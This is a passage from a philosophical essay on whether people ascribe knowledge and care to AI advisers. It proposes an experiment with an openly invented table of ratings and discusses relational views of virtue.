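No published experiment seems to have asked the same people to ascribe both epistemic and moral virtues to the same machine and the same person.

Participants in the study would read how someone at an advice service handled a series of enquiries. The researchers would vary the real author and the named author independently to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label, as Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) did in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* with replies to patients by doctors and a chatbot. Each participant would then rate two epistemic and two moral qualities, one of each kind concerning results and the other motives. The ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, are invented.

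| Statement about the adviser | Named as human | Named as AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually gets the facts right | 5.8 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Usually leaves people better off | 5.7 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Cares about finding out the truth | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Cares about the people who ask | 5.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The gaps between advisers matter more than the ratings, because people may use some words less readily than others whoever the adviser is. With these figures, a researcher who asked only about getting facts right and caring about people would report gaps of 0.2 and 2.4 and conclude that there is a large asymmetry. The full table shows that nearly all of it comes from asking about motives instead of results. Real participants might answer quite differently, so the experiment would be worth running.

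Zhao calculated that a study needs about 137 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a label effect of 0.34 standard deviations. A study comparing two such effects would need considerably more people, because the difference between them would probably be smaller than either effect.

### What the ascriptions prove

These studies are good evidence about how people use words like "virtuous" and "empathic", and about which cues change their minds, such as the author's name and the way others describe the machine. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found the effect its title describes. Describing a model differently doesn't change the model, so ascriptions that shift with the description can't be a reliable guide to what it is like.

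A rating also doesn't show what the person who gave it believes. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, points out that people who call a chatbot conscious in identical words may be pretending, may sincerely believe it or may even be deluded. The same is surely true of "kind". A woman who thanks her chatbot for being kind may mean it no more literally than a sailor who calls the sea cruel, and a seven-point scale doesn't distinguish literal from figurative uses.

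Some philosophers would object to treating virtue as a fact that popular opinion gets right or wrong. On a relational view, an entity belongs to the moral community because of how others relate to it, not because of some property inside it. Gamez and colleagues say such views would include virtuous machines, even though people ascribe virtue to them more weakly. They also cite P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, which argued that holding people responsible rests on attitudes such as gratitude and resentment, and that this practice needs no outside justification. Perhaps calling someone kind is similar, so that a machine people sincerely and steadily treat as kind is kind.

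Whether this is right depends partly on whether virtue is like money, which is money only because people treat it that way, or like poison, which is poisonous whatever people think of it. Social practice certainly settles some things about virtue, such as when generosity becomes wastefulness. It can also extend a word to new things. "Computer" used to mean a person who did calculations, but a laptop is now literally a computer. People might extend "knows" to machines in this way sooner than "cares", and on a relational view that would make the asymmetry claim true, at least for a while.

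People don't use "caring" as they use "money", which is a problem for the relational view. Participants who suspected that an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply thought it less empathic, although an AI had written all the replies. They seem to have thought that empathy depended on something beyond the words. A relationalist can answer that this something is itself a relation, since a reply from another person means that somebody gave up time for you. That fits the experiments, but it does little to support calling machines caring, because it makes caring depend on who wrote the reply and not only on how people treat it.
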